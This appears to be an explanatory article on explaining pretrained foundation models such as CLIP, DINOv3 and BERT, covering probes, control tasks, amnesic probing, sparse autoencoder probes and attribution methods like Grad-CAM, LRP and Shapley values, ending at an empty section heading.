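# Explaining pretrained foundation models and using them to explain other models

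## Pretrained foundation models and what can be explained about them

A foundation model is a machine-learning model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the name in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* because such a model is unfinished by itself and serves as a base for others. Their examples were the language models BERT and GPT-3 and the image-and-text model CLIP. Explainability research, often called explainable AI or XAI, looks for ways to tell people why a model behaves as it does. Foundation models are hard to explain, partly because of their size and partly because they weren't trained for the task at hand. They have also become some of the field's most useful tools, since researchers now use one pretrained model to describe, test or rebuild another.

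The category of foundation models has no sharp boundary. Baxter and Germani (2026), in *Foundational values for foundation models*, treat membership as a matter of degree. In their account, a team may add one small component to a pretrained model or rework most of it, and the more it reworks, the less of the foundation model remains. Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability for Vision Foundation Models*, left out networks whose only pretraining was on ImageNet because it is unclear whether they qualify. ImageNet is the standard collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories.

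### From an image to an answer

An encoder, also called the backbone, is the pretrained network that turns an input into a vector of numbers. A common one for images is ViT-B/16, which has 85 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Given a 224-by-224-pixel photograph of a bird, it cuts the image into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, in 14 rows of 14, and turns each square into a vector of 768 numbers. It adds one more vector, the class token, to gather information from the whole image. Twelve layers then update all 197 vectors, mixing information between them by weighted averaging, an operation called attention.

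The 197 output vectors are the photograph's representation, also called its embedding. For classification, people often keep only the 768 numbers of the class token. These numbers are not yet predictions. Telling ten species of bird apart requires training a head, a small model on top of the representation that performs one task. The simplest head is linear. For each species, it multiplies the 768 numbers by 768 weights and adds up the products and a constant, then predicts the species with the highest total. This head has 7,690 parameters, less than a ten-thousandth of the number in the encoder. The encoder is frozen if it stays unchanged while the head trains. Fine-tuning changes the encoder's parameters as well.

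Frozen encoders can be used for demanding tasks. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) at Meta built an image encoder with 6.7 billion parameters and reached 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet by adding only a linear head. They also trained an object detector with 100 million parameters on top of the same frozen encoder. It matched or beat the best systems of the time, which had all fine-tuned their encoders. For chest X-rays, *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) describes a head with about 2.1 million parameters that takes the 4,096 numbers this encoder produces per image. Classifying bird species, detecting objects and identifying X-ray findings are all downstream tasks, meaning tasks for which people later use the pretrained model.

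### What the encoders learn from

CLIP learned from 400 million images paired with text from the internet. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together, both ending in vectors of the same length. At each step they took $N$ pairs and computed the cosine similarity of every image with every text (1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles). Training raised the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowered that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and text $j$, multiplied by a learned scaling factor. The quantity they minimised is

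$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The left-hand term measures how much probability the true caption gets among all $N$ captions, and the right-hand term measures how much the true image gets among all $N$ images. With $N = 32{,}768$, each step involved about 1.07 billion pairings, of which 32,768 were real.

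CLIP is a vision-language model that embeds images and texts in one vector space, so it can classify images without a trained classification head. The class names are embedded as text, and the model picks the name whose vector is closest to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification. In 2021, without using any of ImageNet's labelled examples, it matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on those examples.

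DINO trains without text. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, took two large crops and several small ones from each image and randomly altered their colours and sharpness. A student network processes all the crops, and a teacher network of the same design processes only the large ones. Each network turns a crop into a probability distribution over many slots that have no assigned meaning, and training pushes the student's distribution for one crop towards the teacher's distribution for a different crop of the same image. The teacher's parameters are a slow moving average of the student's, $\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$, with $\lambda$ rising from 0.996 to 1. The two networks could agree trivially by giving the same output for every image. To prevent this, the method centers the teacher's outputs,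 which keeps any one slot from dominating, and sharpens them, which keeps the distribution from going flat. Downstream users take the output of the backbone and ignore the slots.

Language models learn by predicting text. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, learned to predict the next word from the words before it. BERT learned to fill in a word missing from the middle of a sentence. The vectors these models compute while making a prediction serve as representations of the text.

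In all of these methods the right answer comes from the data: which caption accompanied the image, which crops came from the same photograph, or which word came next. Nobody had to label tumours or favourable reviews, and no step of the training assigned a meaning to any one of the 768 numbers. However, the choice of training data can still prepare an encoder for the benchmarks people use to judge it, even when its objective contains no task. Siméoni and colleagues picked part of DINOv3's training images for their similarity to datasets relevant to downstream tasks, and a tenth of the training used batches from ImageNet alone, without the labels.

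### The thing explained and the tool that explains

*Explainability and vision foundation models*, a survey by Kazmierczak and colleagues published in *Information Fusion* in October 2025, gives an idea of how research divides between explaining foundation models and using them to explain. It covers 122 papers from before February 2025. Of these, 26 are about explaining foundation models themselves. The other 96 use a foundation model to explain something, with 76 concerning built-in explanations and 20 concerning post-hoc methods.

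A built-in (or ante-hoc) explanation comes from the way a model is constructed. The clearest case is the concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first scores concepts people can name, such as "striped" or "has a beak", and then decides from those scores alone. Building one used to require a dataset in which people had labelled every concept. CLIP removed that requirement because it can score an image against any phrase, and about 30 of the 76 papers use concept bottleneck models. About as many rely on chains of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Calling these explanations "built-in" is generous, as Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge, because the network that writes the steps remains as opaque as before. Most of the rest generate a sentence of justification alongside the answer or compare the input with learned typical examples, called prototypes.

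Post-hoc methods explain a model after training, from outside the model. Foundation models now do steps of this work that used to need people or cruder software. SAM, a model that outlines objects, divides an image into meaningful regions so that another method can hide them and record how the prediction changes. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, produces counterfactuals, which are slightly changed inputs that change the output of the model being explained. CLIP finds words for what a set of images has in common. The drawback is that the explanation then depends on a second opaque model. For example, a high CLIP score for "has a beak" may reflect the beak itself or the picture's resemblance to pictures in which beaks usually occur.

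### One model, many models

A foundation model may handle its many tasks with one set of shared mechanisms, or it may be closer to a large collection of separate experts. Bommasani and colleagues called this the "one model–many models" nature of foundation models, a difficulty that hardly arises for a model trained for a single task. They left open where any given model falls between the extremes, but thought it unlikely, for instance, that the parameters GPT-3 uses for arithmetic have much to do with the ones it uses to translate English into French. If the mechanisms are shared, researchers can explain them once and use the result everywhere. If they are separate, every adaptation needs its own study, and an explanation of behaviour on one task need not hold on another, even when the two look the same. GPT-3's accuracy at judging film reviews differed between two phrasings of the request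 that any reader would take to mean the same thing.

When tasks share a frozen encoder and differ only in their linear heads, findings about what the representation contains carry over from one task to another, but what a prediction depends on has to be worked out again for each task. The encoder computes the same representation $z$ of an input whatever the task, and each head computes its own score $w \cdot z + b$, where $w$ holds the head's weights and $b$ is its constant. Suppose one direction in $z$ responds to open water. A head for bird species may give that direction a large weight, because ducks are usually photographed on water, while a head that detects blurred photographs gives it none. Water then raises the first head's score but not the second's, although the two systems share all but a few thousand parameters. Baxter and Germani expect that for any one specialised task, many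 neurons of a large pretrained model will be active without contributing meaningfully to the prediction.

The same caution applies to generalising across inputs. A local explanation accounts for the model's output on one input. A global explanation describes its behaviour over many, for example by collecting the images to which some part of the network responds most strongly. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a local explanation that marks the horizontal stroke as important for one handwritten 7, which does not show that the model recognises every 7 by that stroke. With a foundation model, people can overgeneralise both from one input to all inputs and from one task to the others.

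### Which part to explain, and with what access

Explaining a system built on a foundation model can mean explaining the encoder, the head, a single prediction, or the model after fine-tuning, and these require different methods.

Researchers can test whether an encoder's representation holds some piece of information, usually with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict that information from the representation. They can also look for the encoder's features. A feature is a direction or unit inside the model that responds to some pattern, whether or not people can name it. Sparse autoencoders find features by learning to rewrite a representation as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned set. These features are not always easy to understand. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed people images that strongly activate a feature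 and asked them to click where it would respond in a new image. On a scale where 50 is chance, the features of an encoder trained on labels scored 86. DINOv3 and CLIP encoders of the same size class scored just under 80, and DINOv2 and SigLIP (a relative of CLIP) scored about 71. Performance on downstream tasks did not predict the scores, but a comparison of six models could have revealed only a strong relation.

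A linear head's weights are easy to inspect but hard to understand, because they apply to 768 unnamed numbers. People therefore either find features they can name or replace the representation with concept scores. Attributions and counterfactuals explain a single prediction, which depends on both the encoder and the head. An attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output, and a counterfactual shows what would have had to be different for the output to change.

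Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so findings about the frozen encoder may no longer hold and need retesting. Explanation methods may also work less well on the fine-tuned encoder. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites work in which explanations of zero-shot CLIP classifiers were more faithful than explanations of the fine-tuned versions.

Access to a model often determines what can be explained about it. Many commercial services provide only outputs, so users can send inputs and record the answers. Activations are the numbers a network computes between input and output, including the representation. The weights are the network's parameters. Anyone who has them can compute everything else, including gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input number changes slightly.

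| Question | Part explained | Method | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the representation hold this piece of information? | Encoder | Probe | Activations |
| Which patterns does the encoder respond to? | Encoder | Sparse autoencoder, plus the inputs that activate each feature most | Activations |
| Which concepts drive the classifier's decisions in general? | Head | Concept bottleneck model, or a linear head on named features | Activations, and the head's weights |
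| Which parts of this input raised the score? | Single prediction | Attribution by hiding parts of the input | Outputs only |
| | | Attribution by gradients | Weights |
| What small change would alter the answer? | Single prediction | Counterfactual | Outputs only to test a candidate; weights for a search guided by gradients |
| What explanation does the model write when asked? | Single prediction | Self-explanation in words | Outputs only |
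| On what kinds of input does the system fail? | Encoder and head together | Purpose-built test set | Outputs only |
| What did fine-tuning change? | Fine-tuned model | The same probe or attribution, before and after | As for that method, on both versions |

### Faithful or merely plausible

Any of these methods can produce an explanation that convinces people but is wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how right an explanation seems to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg considered a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, since people will act on it.

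A high attention weight on a word does not establish that the word caused a model's prediction. *A Theoretical Survey on Foundation Models* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an example from an older and much smaller network that classified film reviews. One reviewer called a film a waste of time, and the network gave an output of 0.01, meaning strongly negative. Its attention weights, the multipliers it used to average the words' vectors, were concentrated on "waste". But one can construct a second set of attention weights that falls on entirely different words and get the same output with every other parameter unchanged, so the output did not depend on the original pattern of weights. The word "waste" may still have mattered, because each word's vector in this type of network already contains information from its neighbours, and the word could have affected the output through other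 positions.

The same risk is greater for explanations in words. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote. The training rewards resemblance to human reasons but does nothing to tie the text to the model's computation. Agarwal and colleagues argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) that training large language models favours plausibility in much the same way.

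Some researchers conclude that post-hoc explanation is the wrong approach for important decisions. Fu and colleagues repeat the central argument that an explanation matching the model's computation perfectly could replace the model, so any simpler explanation must be inaccurate somewhere. This argument holds for explanations of the whole model but is weaker for partial ones. In a linear head, for example, the score is exactly the sum of a constant and the products of weights and representation values. Listing those products is a perfectly faithful account of that last step, but it doesn't explain how the encoder produced the values. Similarly, a concept bottleneck model on top of a frozen encoder can be explained exactly from the concept scores onwards, but the steps that produce those scores remain opaque.

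Researchers cannot directly observe the decision process upstream of the head, so they cannot check an explanation against it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that they have to test faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary across tasks and models.

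## Testing what information a representation holds

Probes are simple classifiers that test a representation for some property. They take little compute to train and often score well, but their scores are hard to interpret because training on the labels may have taught the probe to compute the property itself.

### Running a probe

Suppose someone wants to know whether an image encoder represents open water in photographs of birds.

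1. Define the property so that two people would label a photograph the same way.
2. Collect labelled photographs and split them into training, validation and test sets. Each species should appear both with and without water, or the probe can score well by recognising ducks.
3. Run every photograph through the frozen encoder and save the vectors from each layer. ViT-B/16 gives twelve class-token vectors per photograph.
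4. For each layer, train a linear classifier, usually logistic regression. Like a linear head, it computes $w \cdot z + b$ from the representation $z$, and a function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability of water between 0 and 1. Pick the layer and the settings on the validation set.
5. Score the chosen probe on the test set and compare it with always guessing the commonest label.

The comparison in step 5 matters most when one label dominates. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a probe on BERT to label named entities. The probe was 93.5% accurate, but always choosing the most common label would have been 86.1% accurate. Many researchers instead report AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 regardless of how common each label is.

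Probes most easily go wrong at step 2. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset for telling ChatGPT's writing from people's. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, and a probe trained on the last position responded mostly to punctuation.

Collecting labels is also the most laborious part of training a probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from the activations of current language models. With 1 to 10 positive examples, adding hundreds or thousands of negatives raised AUC by about 0.05 over a balanced training set, but this gain nearly disappeared with 50 or more positives.

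The best layer to test differs between kinds of model. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the upper layers of language models mostly hold abstract meaning. In models that combine images and text, the middle layers seem better at capturing how the two relate, while the upper layers often emphasise local details or are biased towards the text.

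### Why high accuracy is not enough

If a representation preserves everything in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. A deep network can learn to find water from raw pixels, but that doesn't show that pixels represent water in any interesting sense. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by memorising. Their real task was to label each word with its part of speech, using 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

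Suppose one probe scores 92% on real labels and 80% on control labels, and a simpler probe scores 88% and 55%. Their selectivities are 12 and 33 points. The simpler probe is better evidence that the representation encodes the property, because it does nearly as well on the real labels and is far less able to memorise. The larger probe's 4 extra points may have come from its greater capacity.

Hewitt and Liang found a more pronounced version of this in ELMo, a 2018 language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was only 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on real tags by 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way to regularize such probes, did not reliably increase selectivity.

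Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's first two layers. Probes on the first layer were more accurate than probes on the second (97.2% vs. 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 vs. 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe predict both real and random tags.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a probe's accuracy on random labels comes from the probe alone. If a representation identifies each word, it gives the probe most of what it needs to look up that word's random label. Low selectivity therefore makes a result ambiguous and does not show that the representation lacks the property. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets low selectivity in the same way.

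A control task should target whatever shortcut the data makes available to the probe. For the water probe, one could give each bird species a random label and see how well the probe learns it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to probes that use states from a model's written reasoning to predict whether patching a state (copying it into another run of the model) will succeed. Patching succeeds more often early in the chain, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position gives the control probes the same shortcut. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

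Another approach measures how hard the property is to learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine sending all the labels to someone who already has the representations, in as few bits as possible. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits: 1 bit at 50%, about 0.15 at 90%. The sender starts with a small block of labels at full price, and both sides train a probe on it. The probe compresses the next block, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and so on:

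$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \sum_{n=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_n \mid z_n)$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible labels, $t_i$ is the number of examples sent by the end of block $i$, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. If a property is clear in the representation, a probe can learn it from few examples, which makes the total short.

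On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The code lengths differed much more, at 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. On the layer below, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real tags had the shorter code (173 kilobits against 302). Voita and Titov also found that code length was more stable than accuracy when they changed the probe's size. Measuring code length requires retraining the probe about ten times on growing portions of the data.

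### Information a model holds and information it uses

A probe can find information that the model never uses. With a linear head, arithmetic shows whether a prediction depends on a particular direction. Let $u$ be a direction of length 1 that a probe has found. Removing it replaces $z$ with $z' = z - (z \cdot u)u$, and if $w$ now stands for the head's weights, the score changes by

$$w \cdot z' - w \cdot z = -(z \cdot u)(w \cdot u)$$

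If $w$ is at right angles to $u$, nothing changes, however well the probe detects water along $u$.

The later layers of an encoder are not linear, so finding out whether the model uses a property held in an earlier layer takes an experiment. Elazar and colleagues' method, amnesic probing, trains a linear probe for the property, removes the directions the probe relies on, and trains a new probe on what is left. It repeats this until no linear probe does appreciably better than guessing the most common label, then runs the altered representations through the rest of the model. If the model gets worse at its original task, it may have been using the property.

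Elazar and colleagues did this to BERT's final representations and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
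| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation to another word | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe easily detected phrase starts, but BERT's last step did not depend on them. BERT may still have used them in an earlier layer, which this test would not detect. The clearest evidence that BERT used a property is for part of speech, where removing it caused a loss of 32 points, compared with 4 for removing random directions.

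The last row shows that removal can accidentally destroy other information. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, so deleting 738 directions leaves little information of any kind, and deleting random directions was almost as destructive. Elazar and colleagues also gave the true labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the procedure had destroyed more than the label information. Removal is especially likely to damage properties correlated with the one being removed. For example, in a collection where most ducks are on water, removing "water" will remove part of "duck".

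Removing too little information is just as misleading. A common shortcut is to delete only the direction a probe found. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained new probes after such deletions, and they recovered the original accuracy in every case checked, for example 0.987 before and 0.988 after. The simplest explanation is duplication. If a representation stores the same value twice, as $(y, y)$, deleting the first copy disables the old probe, but a new probe can still read the second. Any change in the model's output then shows only whether the model relied on the deleted copy.

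When Jiang repeated the deletion until linear probes failed, representations that had looked unimportant turned out to account for most of the models' accuracy. Removing them reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by under 3%. In these models, probes recovered the information best several blocks above the layer where deleting it did the most harm. The models were small and the tasks artificial, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. But refitting a probe after a deletion to check whether information remains takes little compute on models of any size, although it detects only information that a linear probe can read.

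In patching, researchers don't delete anything. They copy an activation from one input's run into another's and see whether the output changes accordingly. This can also mislead. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, describe a patch that changed the answer through a pathway that was dormant until the patch activated it. They also point out that a model may use a feature and still work without it, because a second pathway does the same job. An effect therefore shows what the intervention does, but researchers need further tests to show that the unmodified model works that way.

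### Probing CLIP with words

CLIP's zero-shot classification can serve as a probe that needs no training labels. To test for water, one compares the image with two phrases, such as "a photo of a bird on water" and "a photo of a bird on land". If the image has embedding $z$ and the phrases have embeddings $t_1$ and $t_2$, all scaled to length 1, the image counts as water when $z \cdot t_1 > z \cdot t_2$, or equivalently when $(t_1 - t_2) \cdot z > 0$. This is a linear probe whose weights are the difference between the two text embeddings. Lin and colleagues consider the need for labelled data and a separate classifier for each concept the main drawback of linear probing. Zero-shot classification avoids this, although checking its accuracy still takes some labels.

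A poor score may result from the wording of the phrase. Radford and colleagues reported in 2021 that on most datasets, classifiers trained on CLIP's image features beat its zero-shot predictions by 10 to 25 percentage points, so the features held information that matching images to class names missed. Names can be ambiguous. For example, "crane" is both a bird and a machine. Captions also rarely mention what a picture lacks, so "a photo without water" may end up close to "a photo with water". Several phrasings and an ordinary probe trained on a few hundred labelled images are worth trying before concluding that CLIP doesn't represent something.

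A good score can also mislead because the water phrase, like "has a beak", may respond to whatever usually appears in the same pictures, such as ducks or boats. Testing the phrase on photographs of ducks on land and songbirds beside ponds would reveal this. The method works only on the final vector that CLIP compares with text. Earlier layers and the vectors for individual image squares are not trained to match text, so they need ordinary probes.

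### Plain probes against sparse autoencoder features

If the features a sparse autoencoder finds match real concepts, a probe built on them should need less data and be more robust to misleading data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

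Researchers tested whether practitioners would benefit from adding sparse autoencoder probes to their other methods. For each dataset, they chose the best method on validation data and recorded its test score, once with the sparse autoencoder probes available and once without. With plentiful, balanced data, the sparse autoencoder probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, and having it available slightly lowered average performance. It also brought no average gain with as few as two training examples or with heavily unbalanced classes. In direct comparisons, plain logistic regression outperformed the sparse autoencoder probes when some training labels were wrong and when the test data differed from the training data.

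A feature that responded to the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Part of the disagreement with earlier, more favourable studies is due to the choice of baseline. Sparse autoencoder probes that used only the last token (a word or piece of a word) beat the plain baseline probes on 2.2% of datasets. Letting them use the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but the figure fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use the whole text, through a learned weighted average over all tokens. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies, agree that the choice of baseline matters but caution that it may not explain every difference between papers.

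Later work has mostly confirmed the gap while disputing its cause. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial data whose true features are known. Logistic probes reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best sparse autoencoder, so noisy language data is unlikely to be the only cause of the gap. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) attribute the gap to the learned feature directions. They replaced the sparse autoencoder with an older technique that computes the active features anew for each input, using directions it learned separately. On eight text datasets with Gemma-2-2B, this technique averaged 95.79% accuracy, compared with 95.62% for the plain probe and 94.63% for the sparse autoencoder.

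The lead over the linear probe is tiny, but the more important argument concerns new combinations of concepts. If water always appears with ducks in the training data, a linear probe may learn to detect either one. In artificial data with up to 500 concepts, the older technique scored 0.92 on unseen combinations and the linear probe scored 0.83. The older technique lost this advantage with many more concepts, and no public benchmark tests unseen combinations in natural text.

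Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) are more optimistic. In *Shaped SAEs*, they write that improved sparse autoencoders, including their own, have resolved the earlier objections. Their new design beat raw activations on 36 tasks, but the comparison limited each probe to at most 32 numbers. That limit, which ordinary linear probes don't have, favours representations that pack a concept into few numbers. On Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, the design was only marginally better than other sparse autoencoders.

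A good probe score is also weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has learned real concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), probes using the single best feature reached 0.766 accuracy with a fully trained sparse autoencoder and 0.752 with a partly random one, a difference well within the error bars.

There is less evidence from outside language. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) reports reasonably accurate 100-class probes on DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP (another vision-language model), both on the raw features and on sparse autoencoder features, but without tuning either for each setting. The clearest contrast between probes and individual sparse autoencoder features comes from physics. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted errors in the model's estimate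 of a particle's direction with an AUC of 0.925, while no single sparse autoencoder feature passed the tests for that property. The representation held the information, but the sparse autoencoder had not isolated it in a single feature that a person could inspect.

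## Tracing predictions and similarity scores back to the input

An attribution, unlike a probe, concerns a single input. It divides the model's score for that input among its pixels, image patches or words. A linear head's score is easy to divide among the numbers in the representation. The encoder is nonlinear, so tracing the score back through it to the input requires a rule for dividing the score, and different rules give different attributions for the same prediction.

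### Gradients, relevance and Shapley values

Gradient times input is the simplest rule. If $s$ is the model's score, input number $i$ receives

$$a_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}$$

For a linear model, this is weight times input, and the attributions add up to the score. In a deep network, the gradient only describes the effect of very small changes. Suppose the score for "duck" is $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, where $x_1$ is 1 if the bill is visible and $x_2$ is 1 if the webbed feet are. When both are visible, a small change to either leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero and neither part gets any credit. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real input. In the duck example, it gives each part 0.5. Gradients also become larger and more erratic with every added layer, as *Building and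 Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) points out.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the score and passes it back one layer at a time. A neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ distributes it among the neurons $j$ below according to how much each contributed:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,\rho(w_{jk})}{\sum_{l} a_{l}\,\rho(w_{lk})}\,R_k, \qquad \rho(w) = w + \gamma\max(0, w)$$

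In this formula, $a_j$ is a neuron's activation, $w_{jk}$ is the weight connecting it to neuron $k$, and $\gamma$ is a setting that favours positive contributions. For example, if two neurons with activation 1 and weights 2 and −1 feed an output of 1, their attributions are 2 and −1 with $\gamma = 0$, and 4/3 and −1/3 with $\gamma = 1$. Both pairs add up to 1, and the model doesn't determine which is right. People choose a positive $\gamma$ because it reduces the large cancelling terms that make attributions in deep networks noisy.

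Shapley values come from game theory and need only the model's outputs. One hides parts of the input and records the score $v(S)$ when only the parts in the set $S$ are visible. With $n$ parts, part $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

This is the average change from revealing part $i$, over every possible order of revealing the parts. In the duck example, the bill adds 1 if it is revealed first and nothing if it is revealed second, so it gets 0.5. The values add up to the difference between the full score and the score with everything hidden. An exact calculation for the 196 squares of a ViT-B/16 image would involve about $10^{59}$ subsets, so in practice people sample them. They also have to decide what a hidden part looks like. Grey patches are common, but the model may respond oddly to pictures full of them.

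### What breaks on transformers

Much of the popular software for image attribution dates from the era of convolutional networks. A layer in these networks produces a stack of small maps, called channels, that keep the layout of the image. Grad-CAM weights each channel of the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the score with respect to that channel, then adds the weighted channels together. A vision transformer doesn't have these channels, but you can imitate them by arranging the vectors for the image squares in a grid.

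This doesn't work at the last layer of CLIP's transformers, where only the class token feeds the output and the gradient for every image square is exactly zero. For this reason, *gScoreCAM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the layer before it. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) got the best Grad-CAM maps for ViT-B/16 from layer 8 of 12. Using the software's default layer may therefore produce a blank or misleading map even when the model works well.

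LRP also fails on transformers because its rule assumes fixed weights between neurons, while attention computes its weights from the input and then multiplies them by other activations. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) argues that transformers therefore need their own propagation rules. These rules are laborious to write because each type of module needs its own implementation.

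Another method, attention rollout, uses the attention weights the model already computes. It multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace how information reaches the class token. The result is the same for every class, so it can't explain why the model predicted "duck" rather than "gull". Raw attention also tends to concentrate on a few squares of the image, often in the background.

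### CLIP's inverted maps

With CLIP, one can make an even simpler map by colouring each image square according to the similarity between its output vector and the vector for "a photo of a dog". *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that these maps tend to be brighter around the named object than on it. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average brightness of the object minus that of the background ranged from −27.9 to −9.9 across all five CLIP encoders and all four datasets. Grad-CAM maps were also brighter on the background for ViT-B/16, and showed almost no contrast for ResNet-50.

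Simply reversing the map helps a great deal. On ViT-B/16 and a set of ImageNet photographs, it raised the overlap with the object from 27.9% to 48.0%, against 28.6% for Grad-CAM. (Overlap is the area that the map and the object share, divided by the area that either covers.)

The cause of the inversion is less clear. *Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022) blamed the pooling step, which combines the squares into one vector. Li and colleagues instead blame attention layers that link squares with unrelated content. CLIP's ResNets also produce inverted maps, and they are convolutional until a final attention layer. They don't settle the question because that layer is also their pooling step.

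Li and colleagues take the inversion as a sign that CLIP favours the background, but the maps are weak evidence for this. CLIP never compares the vector of a single square with a caption, so the maps don't trace anything it computed back to the input.

CLIP Surgery corrects CLIP's similarity maps without any training. It runs a second path beside the original network, in which image squares attend to other squares with similar content. This path leaves out the layers between the attention steps. The method then subtracts what the maps for different class names have in common, since even an empty caption produces much the same bright spots. On one dataset, the contrast for ViT-B/16 rose from −16.7 to 31.2 with the new path and to 34.3 with the subtraction. The resulting maps find objects well, but they, too, come from a computation that the original model doesn't perform.

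### Repairs and their measured gains

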